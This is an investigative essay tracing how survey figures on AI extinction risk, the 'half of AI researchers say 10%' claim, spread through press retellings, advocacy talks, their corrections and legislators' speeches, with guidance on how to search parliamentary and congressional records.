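Mathematics may provide a clearer test. In 2023 respondents expected AI to routinely produce and prove theorems fit for top journals 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, and so no earlier than 2043. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. Whether they meet the survey's definition depends on how journals judge them and how much the AI did on its own, since the definition requires it to choose the theorems as well as prove them. If they do, the respondents' forecast was at least 17 years too late.

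Nobody can score the extinction answers in this way. Humanity's survival would not show that an estimate of 10 percent was too high, because survival would be the most likely result even if the estimate were right.

### What other panels have answered

The closest comparison is a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarize. It went to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 took part, a response rate of 20 percent. Respondents considered the same five outcomes of HLMI and gave an extremely bad one a median probability of 2 percent. AI Impacts got a median of 5 percent from authors at the same conferences in both 2016 and 2022. Medians jump between round numbers, so the underlying difference may be small, but a different team with a slightly better response rate found less worry.

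In 2022, Karger and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave a median of 0.38 percent, about a thirteenth of the AI Impacts median. The AI experts in the study gave 3 percent, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 10 percent, so they do not clearly disagree with the AI Impacts respondents. The study's question was also narrower than the AI Impacts question, because it had a deadline and left out disempowerment.

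The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing panel that makes specific predictions, and it measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article from September 2026. In late spring the institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. This definition includes many disasters short of extinction but excludes a loss of human power that kills no one. Other questions will have answers sooner. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

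Two further results show how easily expert panels can be confused with one another. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put a 10 percent chance on AI causing catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm here meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards, so a financial crash with no deaths would qualify. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a question much closer to the one AI Impacts used. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent, some respondents thought the risk was low, and others said too little is known to give an estimate.

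| Panel | Number answering | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023, general wording | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | Median 2% |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022, AI experts | – | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022, superforecasters | 88 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
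| MIT AI Risk Initiative | over 270 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years | 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet | 50 | Extinction or comparable loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80% |

University College London's 2025 survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had about 4,250 respondents, roughly half as many again as AI Impacts' 2023 survey. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace compares the two surveys' methods but not their answers. The UCL survey's response rate was much lower, and she could find no report of efforts to measure non-response bias. Grace is judging a rival survey, but on her figures its larger size does not make it a better guide to the field's views.

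### Whether policy should use such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so an estimate of its probability is only a forecaster's judgment expressed as a number. Forecasters can earn trust by being right often, but not about events this rare, because estimates of 1 percent and 0.01 percent will look equally good for a very long time. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a government owes people reasons they can examine before it restricts what they do, and that an unsupported estimate doesn't provide such reasons.

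Grace concedes much of this. She writes in the FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that the best response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis. Her critic Dietterich also wants funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit. Grace disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what to do in the meantime. She argues that every policy, including leaving AI alone, is a bet on the future, and that a legislator who ignores the researchers' guesses will end up relying on somebody else's.

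The exact percentage matters less to her than the fact that so many researchers see a risk worth taking seriously. This weaker claim holds against most of the objections. Even with the severe non-response bias assumed in the calculation above, three in ten researchers would put the risk at 10 percent or more. That is a good reason to investigate the danger, but a legislator cannot use it to determine how large the danger is.

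Advocates of precaution argue that even a small chance of extinction justifies action because the loss would be so great. With 8.3 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent implies about 32 million expected deaths, and 5 percent implies 415 million. Either number would justify a great deal of spending on prevention, so the disagreement between the panels hardly matters. But the argument works only if the probability is above some minimum. At 0.0001 percent, the expected number of deaths is 8,300, and Karger's experiment with the two question formats suggests that some people's estimates can fall that far when the question changes. The calculation also leaves out a precaution's downsides and whether it would work. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the risk is well under 1 percent. Halting AI development would give up large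 benefits, and the case for it depends heavily on whether the true figure is nearer 0.4 percent or 10 percent.

A legislator arguing for a modest measure could quote a different result from the same survey instead of the probabilities. In 2023, 70 percent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. Respondents showed much less support for slowing AI down. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one.

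## Following the figure through the press and advocacy talks

The claim about half of AI researchers took its popular form between March 9 and April 25, 2023. For each retelling, an investigator needs the date, the exact words, the source the speaker named and the audience. These details should all come from the original article or recording.

### AI Impacts' own release

On August 4, 2022, Katja Grace announced the results of that year's survey on the AI Impacts blog in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022). The post included two results that could support the later claim. On the extremely-bad-outcome question, 48 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and on the control wording, the median answer was 10 percent. Grace did not say what share of people that median represented, so anyone who later wrote "half" had either rounded up the 48 percent or inferred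 it from the median. Because the two methods produce nearly the same sentence, readers have to check the words around the number to tell which question a speaker used.

Grace also reported results that most retellings left out. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. The median answer was also lower for the general wording than for the wording about control, which she called weird.

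Grace herself was the first to shorten the question. In the body of her post she writes "x-risk" (existential risk) in one case and "human extinction" in the other, and the full phrase about disempowerment appears only in the footnotes. A reader complained in the comments that using two terms for the same outcome was confusing. A journalist who wrote only "extinction" may therefore have been accurately repeating AI Impacts' wording.

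A list below the post shows 52 other web pages that link to it. Judging by their titles, the first 24 are all copies of two Vox articles about effective altruism, so counting links would give 24 retellings instead of two. One copying site had replaced words with synonyms, producing the headline "Efficient altruism went from underfunded thought to philanthropic pressure".

Most of the retellings below link to AI Impacts' longer page on the survey, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), rather than to Grace's post. AI Impacts last updated that page on May 26, 2023, after all of the retellings had appeared, so checking what a speaker could have read there requires an archived copy from the week of the retelling.

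### The retellings of spring 2023

On March 8, 2023, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) repeated that the median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5 percent chance. The next day, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin presented a much more alarming version to an invited audience in San Francisco. They had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, and were already known for the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*.

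In *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin told the audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". The statistic appears at three points in the video: in a clip before the introductions, about five minutes in, and near the end. The second time, the speaker immediately repeats it for emphasis. The phrase "inability to control" shows that the figure comes from the version of the survey question about control. Harris and Raskin kept the 10 percent threshold and the cause of the catastrophe, but they dropped disempowerment and generalized from the 162 respondents to "AI researchers".

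A second transcript, from The Singju Post, gives the statistic in the same words, though the two transcripts differ slightly in the next sentence. The first also misspells the name of Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder who introduced the speakers, as "Steve Wonzink". Because of such discrepancies, any argument that depends on a single word has to be checked against the recording.

Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the YouTube page for the recording, dates the talk to March 9 and the video's publication to April 5. Harris promoted the video on April 13. Anyone who repeated the talk's wording in late March must therefore have got it from someone who attended, from another version of the presentation or from something else the speakers had said or written. The page lists the survey as its first source, but it also lists a Washington Post article from March 14, so the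 Center compiled at least part of the list after the talk. The list is good evidence of the source the organizers stand behind, but weaker evidence of where the speakers first found the number.

The statistic did not fit the rest of the talk well. Harris and Raskin told the audience that they had not come to discuss an "AGI apocalypse", in which AI outgrows human control and kills everyone, although they called it a real concern. They were mainly worried about companies racing to put existing chatbots into products, and their examples included scams with cloned voices and a Snapchat chatbot giving dating advice to a supposed 13-year-old. They asked for slower public releases and said explicitly that they were not asking for a halt to research. The survey question was about "future advanced AI systems", which a researcher can fear without objecting to existing chatbots in products.

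Three days after the talk, the New York Times published Ezra Klein's column *This Changes Everything* (Klein, 2023), which quoted the control wording in full and gave its median of 10 percent. This is the most complete of the retellings, although it does not mention that the general wording had a median of 5 percent, or how many people answered. Klein then asked whether readers would work on a technology with a 10 percent chance of "wiping out humanity", leaving out disempowerment one paragraph after quoting it. He probably relied on AI Impacts rather than Harris and Raskin, since he gave the median, as Grace had, and the exact question from her footnote. Elsewhere in the column he quotes Grace on slowing AI down but does not mention that she led the survey.

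Harris and Raskin changed their version when they put it in writing. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin 2023), their March 24 New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, restored the phrase about disempowerment. The phrase could have come from the survey page, which the essay linked to, or from Klein's column in the same newspaper. But the essay left out the inability to control AI and referred only to "future A.I. systems". Readers would naturally take that for the general wording of the question, to which fewer than half of respondents had answered 10 percent or more.

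The essay also gives the wrong number of respondents. Harari and his co-authors wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" took the survey, and that half of them gave this answer. That is the total for the whole survey, and only 162 of them answered the control wording. AI Impacts also did not select respondents for being "top" academics or for working at leading companies.

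An NBC Nightly News interview, broadcast about four months after ChatGPT launched, drew on a different survey question. The anchor, Lester Holt, told viewers that Raskin was pointing to a survey in which "nearly half" of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That figure is the 48 percent from the extremely-bad-outcome question. By saying "nearly" and "like", Holt kept qualifications that the talk had dropped, but he left out the assumption that HLMI would exist. When Holt asked Raskin for his own view, Raskin said he didn't know.

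The physicist Max Tegmark, who works on AI safety, gave the shortest version of the claim. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in Time on April 25, Tegmark (2023) wrote that half of AI researchers give AI "at least 10% chance of causing human extinction", and linked the words "10% chance" to the AI Impacts page. He did not mention disempowerment or loss of control in the claim. Later in the article he repeated it about "half of all AI researchers", which applies a result about some conference authors to the entire profession.

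| Date in 2023 | Retelling | Question that fits the number | Disempowerment mentioned? | Whose view it was said to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Harris and Raskin, talk | Control wording | No | AI researchers |
| March 12 | Klein, column | Control wording | Yes | AI experts |
| March 24 | Harari and colleagues, essay | Control wording, without mention of control | Yes | Over 700 top academics and researchers |
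| Around late March | NBC Nightly News, interview | Extremely bad outcome | Not part of the question | AI researchers |
| April 25 | Tegmark, article | Control wording, without mention of control | No | AI researchers, later "all" of them |

The claim omitted disempowerment on March 9, included it on March 12 and 24, and omitted it again in April, because writers went back to different earlier texts. An investigator who assumed that the least accurate version was the latest would wrongly place the talk after the essay.

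Other outlets then repeated the retellings. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023), a South African column from April 17, quotes the sentence about the survey from the New York Times essay and credits its three authors. Futurism quoted Tegmark's sentence verbatim. Both outlets name a retelling as their source, so neither is independent evidence of what the survey found.

*Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers*, an article on the men's lifestyle site BroBible, quotes the talk accurately in its text, but its headline leaves out the 10 percent figure and reports only that half of researchers "believe AI could cause humans to go extinct". Many readers will take this to mean that half of researchers expect extinction. Taken literally, the headline's "half" is probably too low, since about three-quarters of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome a nonzero chance.

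### The airplane comparison

Right after citing the statistic, Harris and Raskin asked their audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it said there was a 10 percent chance that everybody goes down. This talk is the earliest dated use of the comparison among the retellings, but they had been presenting the same material elsewhere and may have used it before. The comparison also opened the March 24 essay, so newspaper readers saw it nearly two weeks before the video was public. When Raskin used it on NBC, Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!"

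The comparison makes it easier to see why 10 percent is a lot, and it understates the survey in two ways. If the other half of the engineers saw no danger, the average estimate across all the engineers would be 5 percent, whereas the mean answer to the control wording in 2022 was 20.5 percent. The harm in the comparison is also smaller, because a plane crash leaves most of humanity alive.

The plane comparison also credits the respondents with knowledge they did not have. Engineers who say a plane may crash have its drawings, its test results and the record of similar planes, whereas the survey's respondents were guessing about machines that did not exist. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, one of the corrections published that spring, Mathias Sundin of the news site Warp News compares this to asking the Wright brothers about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet.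 He adds that there is not even a blueprint for the "airplane". AI has advanced greatly since he wrote, but his point about what the respondents could know in 2022 still holds.

In the plane comparison, the passenger also faces the danger today and can avoid it by not boarding. The two extinction questions in the 2022 survey had no deadline, and neither asked whether the risk was worth taking. The comparison also has no equivalent to the "extremely good" long-run outcome, to which the same survey's respondents gave an average probability of 24 percent. Someone could see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still want to build the technology, perhaps with more safety research. In the survey, 69 percent of respondents wanted society to prioritize that research more.

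Near the end of the talk, Harris and Raskin changed the comparison, saying that companies were racing to "onboard humanity onto that plane", so the passengers no longer had a choice. This is a better argument, because it is wrong to impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it, even if the engineers are willing to board. But it depends on a view about consent, which a survey of researchers cannot establish.

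Tegmark instead imagined half of all astronomers giving an approaching asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. His version keeps "at least" and gets the scale of the disaster right. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, so his analogy gives the researchers even more authority than the engineer analogy did. An asteroid also brings no benefits. Tegmark anticipated this objection and granted that superintelligence could have a "huge upside" if it is aligned with human goals.

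The airplane analogy helps trace the claim because it does not appear in the survey. A speaker who used it with the statistic in 2023 had probably taken both from Harris and Raskin, directly or through someone else, as Stuff's columnist did.

### Who heard the talk

The organizers described the March 9 audience as "leading technologists and decision-makers" able to influence the future of large language models. The phrase could include public officials, but it fits company executives just as well. Harris and Raskin told the audience that some of them might be industry people worried about AI.

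They gave the presentation in other cities too. TED Tech's *The AI Dilemma*, a listing for the podcast version, describes presentations to "heads of institutions and major media organizations" in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Tristan Harris gave a similar account to the podcaster Sam Harris in 2026. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he and Raskin interviewed what he called the top 100 people in AI in January 2023, then turned the interviews into a presentation and took it to the same three cities. None of these accounts names a member of Congress or a congressional staffer in the audience, though some may have attended in Washington.

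The strongest claim that the talk reached officials comes from the Center for Humane Technology itself. On its page *The AI Dilemma*, which describes the talk's impact and ends with a request for donations, the Center credits the talk with informing policy discussions, "including briefings to governors and their offices". The Center does not name the governors or give dates, and even briefings informed by the talk may not have included the survey figure.

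Two other facts concern the speakers' political contacts rather than the talk's audience. Wozniak mentioned in his introduction that Harris and Raskin had advised members of Congress, but he was describing their earlier work. KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that Harris was among the technology leaders who met President Biden in San Francisco that June. The meeting shows that Harris had access to the president three months after the talk, but not that Biden had seen the talk or that Harris brought up the survey.

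The online audience was far larger. One copy of the YouTube page shows 3.39 million views, and the Center later claimed 3.6 million. View counts don't give the number of people reached, because some viewers will have watched more than once and a single view can reach a whole group. One commenter wrote of playing the video to middle-school classes. The Center also urged viewers to consider calling their political representatives to ask for hearings on AI risk. The figure could therefore have reached legislators through viewers, even if nobody important attended in person, but the request shows only what the organizers wanted viewers to do.

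| Possible contact with officials | What the sources establish | What remains supposition |
|---|---|---|
| Talk in San Francisco, March 9 | Invited "technologists and decision-makers" attended | That any of them held public office |
| Presentations in Washington | Harris and Raskin gave the material there | That legislators or their staff attended |
| Briefings to governors | The Center claims they took place | That the briefings included the survey figure |
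| Meeting with President Biden, June | Harris took part | That he mentioned the survey |

### The corrections and what came of them

Sundin's correction and another by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, appeared in late April. Both discuss Tegmark's article, so neither can have been finished before April 25. By then the talk, the column and the essay had been circulating for weeks.

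Weiss-Blatt called the claim false in *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, an article for the technology news site Techdirt. She objected to the vague word "disempowerment", the lack of a time limit and the small number of answers. She also quoted Grace, who had conceded on a podcast that survey answers can be "very noisy" but said they might still be good evidence when averaged. That is a reasonable defense of the survey, but it does not help speakers who quote a single question.

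Weiss-Blatt's other main objection was to the people behind the survey. She noted that the FTX Future Fund, backed by the later disgraced cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged up to $250,000 for it, but the money never came because FTX went bankrupt. Such ties don't show whether Harris and Tegmark quoted the survey correctly.

Sundin's best argument was that the speakers had chosen, from two very similar questions, the one whose median was twice as high. To show what selective quotation can do, he wrote his own headline from the same survey: "AI researchers: 50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" He also counted 110 people who put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 50 percent or more, and 50 who did so for an extremely bad outcome. He wanted readers to treat the survey as one data point among many, not to ignore it. He relied heavily on the mistaken 4 percent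 response rate, but his argument about selection does not depend on it.

The corrections also contain errors. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the survey came up three times in the talk, but her example combines the talk's words with "over 700 top academics and researchers", a phrase from the essay. She also listed NBC among the places where Harris had cited the survey, but in the broadcast Holt, not Harris, described it, and he credited Raskin.

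Both writers say that 81 people gave 10 percent or more on the control wording. Weiss-Blatt credits the number to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, and Sundin also refers readers to Mitchell's fact-check. Since 81 is exactly half of 162, someone probably calculated it from the median instead of counting the answers. If the median was 10 and exactly 81 people were at or above it, nobody answered exactly 10, which is hard to believe for such a round number. The true count was almost certainly higher, so the critics, like the speakers, had repeated a slightly wrong figure.

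Neither writer complained that Harris, Raskin and Tegmark had left out disempowerment, although the omission changed the meaning of the question. The argument that followed was mostly about response rates and sample size. A speaker could have met the critics' objections by adding a sentence about the number of respondents, and gone on saying "extinction".

Weiss-Blatt asked both the New York Times and Time to publish corrections. Neither her article nor Sundin's includes a reply from the speakers, and the Center does not mention the dispute on its page about the talk's impact. The sentence about the survey is the same in a blog extract of the New York Times essay from March 27, *On the hazards of artificial intelligence* (2023), and in a copy printed on April 30. That copy was printed at most five days after Tegmark's article appeared, too soon to show that the newspaper had rejected the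 request. In October 2026, more than three years later, both of Tegmark's sentences were still unchanged in his Time article.

Harris and Raskin presented their material again in May 2023, at Summit At Sea. The organizers' summary, *Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin discuss The AI Dilemma*, does not mention the survey, so checking whether they had changed their line about it would require the recording. Holt's more careful wording on NBC cannot have been a response to the critics, because he used it about a month before the critics wrote.

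The airplane analogy has since lost its connection to the survey. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety warning them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A single official had replaced half the engineers, and the 10 percent now stood for personal estimates by people inside AI companies. A politician who mentions a plane today may therefore never have heard of the AI Impacts surveys. If the politician mentions half the engineers, that is still a good sign that their source goes back to the spring of 2023.

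## Finding the figure in legislators' speeches and identifying its source

A search for "half of AI researchers" misses the two House of Lords speeches closest to the popular claim. Lord Strasburger, in January 2026, said "a majority" instead. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, in July 2023, asked about engineers and an aeroplane and cited no survey. An investigator therefore has to search for each part of the claim separately and then trace its source.

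### Searching official records

The main records are Hansard for the UK Parliament, the Congressional Record for floor speeches in the US Congress, and published transcripts for congressional hearings. State legislatures also publish bill analyses, which staff write for the members who will vote on the bill.

Hansard's editors leave out repetitions and correct obvious mistakes, so the video is better evidence when a speaker's mistake matters. Members of Congress can add text to the Congressional Record that they never spoke. Hearing transcripts can be slow to appear. The Senate held a hearing on AI on July 25, 2023, but the official volume, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.*, came out in 2024. Besides the spoken words, it includes the witnesses' written statements and a Wall Street Journal article that Senator Josh Hawley submitted. Someone who finds a sentence from that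 article through a text search could mistake it for something said at the hearing.

Unofficial copies are often easier to search. Parallel Parliament, which republishes Hansard, lists each member's speeches together. However, it dates Fairfax's speech only as "2 years, 5 months ago", so the calendar date has to come from the full debate.

The most useful searches combine terms from two rows of this table.

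| Part of the claim | Terms to search for |
|---|---|
| The survey | "survey", "AI researchers", "AI experts", "AI Impacts" |
| The share | "half", "nearly half", "majority", "48" |
| The probability | "10%", "10 percent", "10 per cent", "one in ten", "5%" |
| The harm | "extinction", "as bad as", "wipe out", "disempowerment", "existential catastrophe" |
| The comparison | "aeroplane", "airplane", "plane", "engineers", "board" |

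A search for "survey" and "extinction" together finds Strasburger's speech, and one for "aeroplane" and "engineers" finds Fairfax's. A search for "AI Impacts" finds neither. Hansard prints "10%" where the Senate transcript has "10 percent", so a search for one form can miss the other.

Mistakes in the press suggest further search terms. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the full phrase about disempowerment but calls the 2023 survey's median of 5 percent the "mean prediction". A legislator who relied on that article might say that researchers "on average" see a 5 percent chance, so "average" belongs on the list.

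Broad search terms also return false matches. In the Senate hearing, "at least a 10 percent" matches Hawley's question about Google's stake in Anthropic, and "plane" and "crash" match an explanation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of how regulators learn from accidents. "Five to 20" appears in Fairfax's speech, where he said the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought dangerous systems might become possible within five to 20 years.

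### What an empty result means

A search that finds nothing is evidence that the figure is absent only if the search would have found it had it been there. One check is to run the same search terms on a speech known to contain the claim, such as Strasburger's. If they miss the claim there, they would probably also miss it in speeches by other legislators who paraphrase as freely as he did.

The investigator should also list the records searched, the dates covered and the search terms used. Anyone can verify a narrow finding such as "No senator cited the survey at this hearing", but claiming that "Congress ignored the survey" would require searching floor speeches, the hearings of every committee that dealt with AI, written statements and members' own websites. The investigator should mark any unsearched records as unsearched, because readers can mistake a blank in a table of results for a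 negative finding.

### Lord Strasburger's "majority"

On January 29, 2026, the House of Lords held a short debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, told the House that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to artificial superintelligence (ASI) causing "an outcome as bad as human extinction" (House of Lords, 2026). He did not name the survey or the people who ran it.

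| Feature | Strasburger | 2022 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | Matches | Does not match |
| Share giving 10 percent or more | "A majority" | 48% on the extremely-bad-outcome question; at least half on the control wording | 38% to 51%, depending on the question |
| What causes the harm | Superintelligence | HLMI, AI advances or loss of control | The same |
| Description of the harm | "As bad as human extinction" | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", or extinction or similar disempowerment | "Outcomes as bad as human extinction", in the preprint's abstract |

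The year, the people surveyed and the 10 percent threshold together suggest that the figure comes from AI Impacts. Karger and colleagues also surveyed AI experts in 2022, but those experts' median estimate was 3 percent, so a majority could not have answered 10 percent or more.

The source of "a majority" is harder to identify. It may be the 48 percent in the 2022 edition, which one person may have rounded up to "half" and another then changed to "a majority". The word might also come from the control wording in either edition.

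No edition of the survey asked about superintelligence. Strasburger defined ASI as AI "far superior to the best human brains", which is a higher bar than HLMI. This change does little to identify his source, because he or an assistant may have made it to fit the survey to the motion. The debate was about superintelligence, and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened it, had already introduced the abbreviation ASI. The Washington Examiner had made the same substitution in a headline about the 2023 edition, *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. "High-level machine intelligence" is an awkward phrase, so different people will replace it with the same familiar word without copying one another.

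The description of the harm is the best clue to the figure's source. In the abstract of their preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues write that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to advanced AI leading to "outcomes as bad as human extinction". Strasburger's sentence has the same construction and almost the same ending. The words "as bad as" do not appear in any of the survey questions or in any of the retellings from the spring of 2023.

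His sentence therefore seems to combine the year of one edition with the language of another. The simplest explanation is that someone took the wording and the top of the range from the abstract but gave the wrong year. Or someone may have started from an older text about the 2022 survey and updated its wording after the preprint came out. A dated document could show which explanation is right. If a text from before January 2024 already described the 2022 result as "as bad as human extinction", the phrase need not have come from the preprint.

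### Testing possible sources for Strasburger's sentence

A good candidate has to predate the speech and match its year, share and phrase. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* fails that test. This page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone, refers to the 2022 survey but gives the share as 48 percent and quotes the label "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It also wrongly describes the respondents as conference attendees, when they were authors. Strasburger called them "AI researchers". The page shows that people were still citing the 2022 edition after newer results were available.

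The October 2025 journal article is more promising because it came out three months before the debate and reports the 2022 and 2023 editions together, so a hurried reader could easily attach the wrong year to a result. But that reader would have had to overlook the 2023 edition, which has by far the larger sample.

Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI is another obvious place for a speechwriter to look. Editors may have changed the sentence since January or even taken it from the speech, so an investigator can use the page history to open the version that was live on January 28, 2026, rather than rely on the current one. If "2022", "majority" and "as bad as" all appear in the same sentence there, the history will also show when an editor added them and which source the editor cited.

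The next possible source is a campaign briefing. Hunt began by thanking ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, for "the support it is giving me". If the group sent a briefing to everyone on the speakers' list, Strasburger could have taken the figure from it. But Hunt quoted Amodei and the UK's AI Security Institute, not the survey, and neither of the next two speakers after Strasburger mentioned a survey. This is only weak evidence against a shared briefing, because people who work from the same one often choose different parts of it. The House of Lords Library also prepares and publishes briefings for many debates.

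A sentence in a speech may have no earlier written source, because a chatbot may have composed it. In the same debate, the Bishop of Hereford said he imagined that many peers had consulted ChatGPT for their speeches, "for research purposes only". A chatbot asked for statistics on AI risk could easily merge two editions of a survey into one sentence. Nothing suggests that Strasburger used a chatbot, but investigators will have to allow for this possibility from now on.

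### "5% to 20%"

In his next sentence, Strasburger said more vaguely that "reviews of expert reviews" suggest a 5 to 20 percent probability of an existential catastrophe. The second "reviews" may be a slip for "surveys" or "views". He named no author or date. The term "existential catastrophe" also usually covers more than extinction.

These numbers may also come from AI Impacts. The medians and means for the extinction-or-disempowerment questions ran from 5 to 20.5 percent in 2022 and from 5 to 19.4 percent in 2023, and combining and rounding them gives roughly his range. If so, Strasburger presented one series of surveys as two separate pieces of evidence.

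The match could easily be a coincidence, because 5 and 20 are the kind of round numbers people choose for a range. But a range that starts at 5 percent leaves out the medians from the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Karger and colleagues, which were all 3 percent or lower.

To trace the range, a researcher can search texts from before the debate for "5% to 20%", "5-20%" and "between 5 and 20 per cent", then check whether the 2022 survey appears nearby. Strasburger might have come across either sentence separately, but a document containing both, one after the other, would almost certainly be his source or closely related to it.

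He added that even a 1 percent risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. This is not evidence that he drew on Harris and Raskin's airplane comparison. Speakers on AI safety often cite aviation, and he mentioned neither engineers nor passengers deciding whether to board.

### Lord Fairfax's aeroplane

On July 24, 2023, the Lords debated advanced AI and how to regulate it. Fairfax warned about extinction in his five-minute speech (*Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*). He asked whether his listeners would board an aeroplane if the engineers who designed it gave it "a 5% chance of crashing", a question he called "well-known".

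Fairfax's version puts the chance at 5 percent and attributes that estimate to the engineers as a group, whereas in the version Harris and Raskin had popularized that spring, half the engineers saw a 10 percent chance.

The 5 percent figure could have arisen in at least three ways. In both editions of the survey that were public at the time, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, so someone who knew the results might have changed the comparison to describe the typical respondent. Someone might instead have multiplied one half by 10 percent. Or Fairfax may have misremembered the question, or picked a lower number because even a 5 percent risk would keep most people off a plane. All three would produce the same sentence, so the wording cannot show which is right.

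Fairfax thanked an unnamed "brilliant young AI researcher at Cambridge". A specialist might well have known the median, which makes the first route a little more plausible. But Fairfax did not say how the researcher had helped him, and it may not have been with the aeroplane comparison.

Another peer, Lord Browne of Ladyton, mentioned a different channel, the "briefings we all received in anticipation of this debate" (House of Lords, 2023). Outside documents therefore reached the speakers, but the concerns he describes were about the use of AI in policing, justice and the pursuit of benefit fraud. Briefings on those subjects are unlikely to have included a statistic about extinction, although some peers may have received others.

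Fairfax was careful about sources elsewhere in the speech, crediting an estimate of job losses to Goldman Sachs and a forecast about neural networks to Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. He also quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published that May, signed by many AI scientists and executives. He gave no source for the aeroplane comparison, presumably because he thought it was in common use. People had already begun to repeat it without mentioning the survey that inspired it. Fairfax's speech therefore belongs in a history of the comparison but should not be counted as a citation of the survey.

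### Julian Hill names his source

Julian Hill, a Labor member of the Australian House of Representatives, raised the risks of advanced AI on February 6, 2023, before the popular claim had formed. In the published text of his speech, *Action by governments to grapple with the impact of AGI* (Hill, 2023), he read out two passages, then revealed that ChatGPT had written them. He said he had spent time over the summer talking with leading researchers, and that the rest of his remarks drew on an article by Wim Naudé and Otto Barten.

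Politicians are rarely this open, and Hill's openness makes the next step easy. An investigator can compare the article with the speech and mark the sentences he took from it. Only that comparison can separate the borrowed points from his own, because his acknowledgment covers everything after the ChatGPT passages.

Hill relied on the worries of people he called "far cleverer than me" and on comparisons with climate change and nuclear weapons. He did not cite a survey or give any probability of extinction, although the 2022 results had been public for six months and the 48 percent figure would have suited his argument that the danger was real. His speech is useful mainly as a check on the idea that the survey brought extinction risk into parliaments, because it shows that at least one legislator was calling for a government response without citing it.

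### Senators and witnesses in Washington

The distinction between a legislator's words and a witness's is especially important in American hearings, because both appear in the same document. News reports may describe a witness's number as something "the Senate heard", and later writers can then report it as something senators believe.

At the hearing of July 25, 2023, no senator or witness cited a survey of AI researchers from the opening statements to the discussion of open-source models near the end. The statistic seems like a natural fit for that hearing, because three prominent figures in AI testified about risks that included extinction, three months after Tegmark's article.

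Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, spoke of "potentially even human extinction". He credited the point to the testimony he had read from the witnesses and to the many other experts who had mentioned it. He relied on the opinions of named people rather than on a percentage of unnamed experts.

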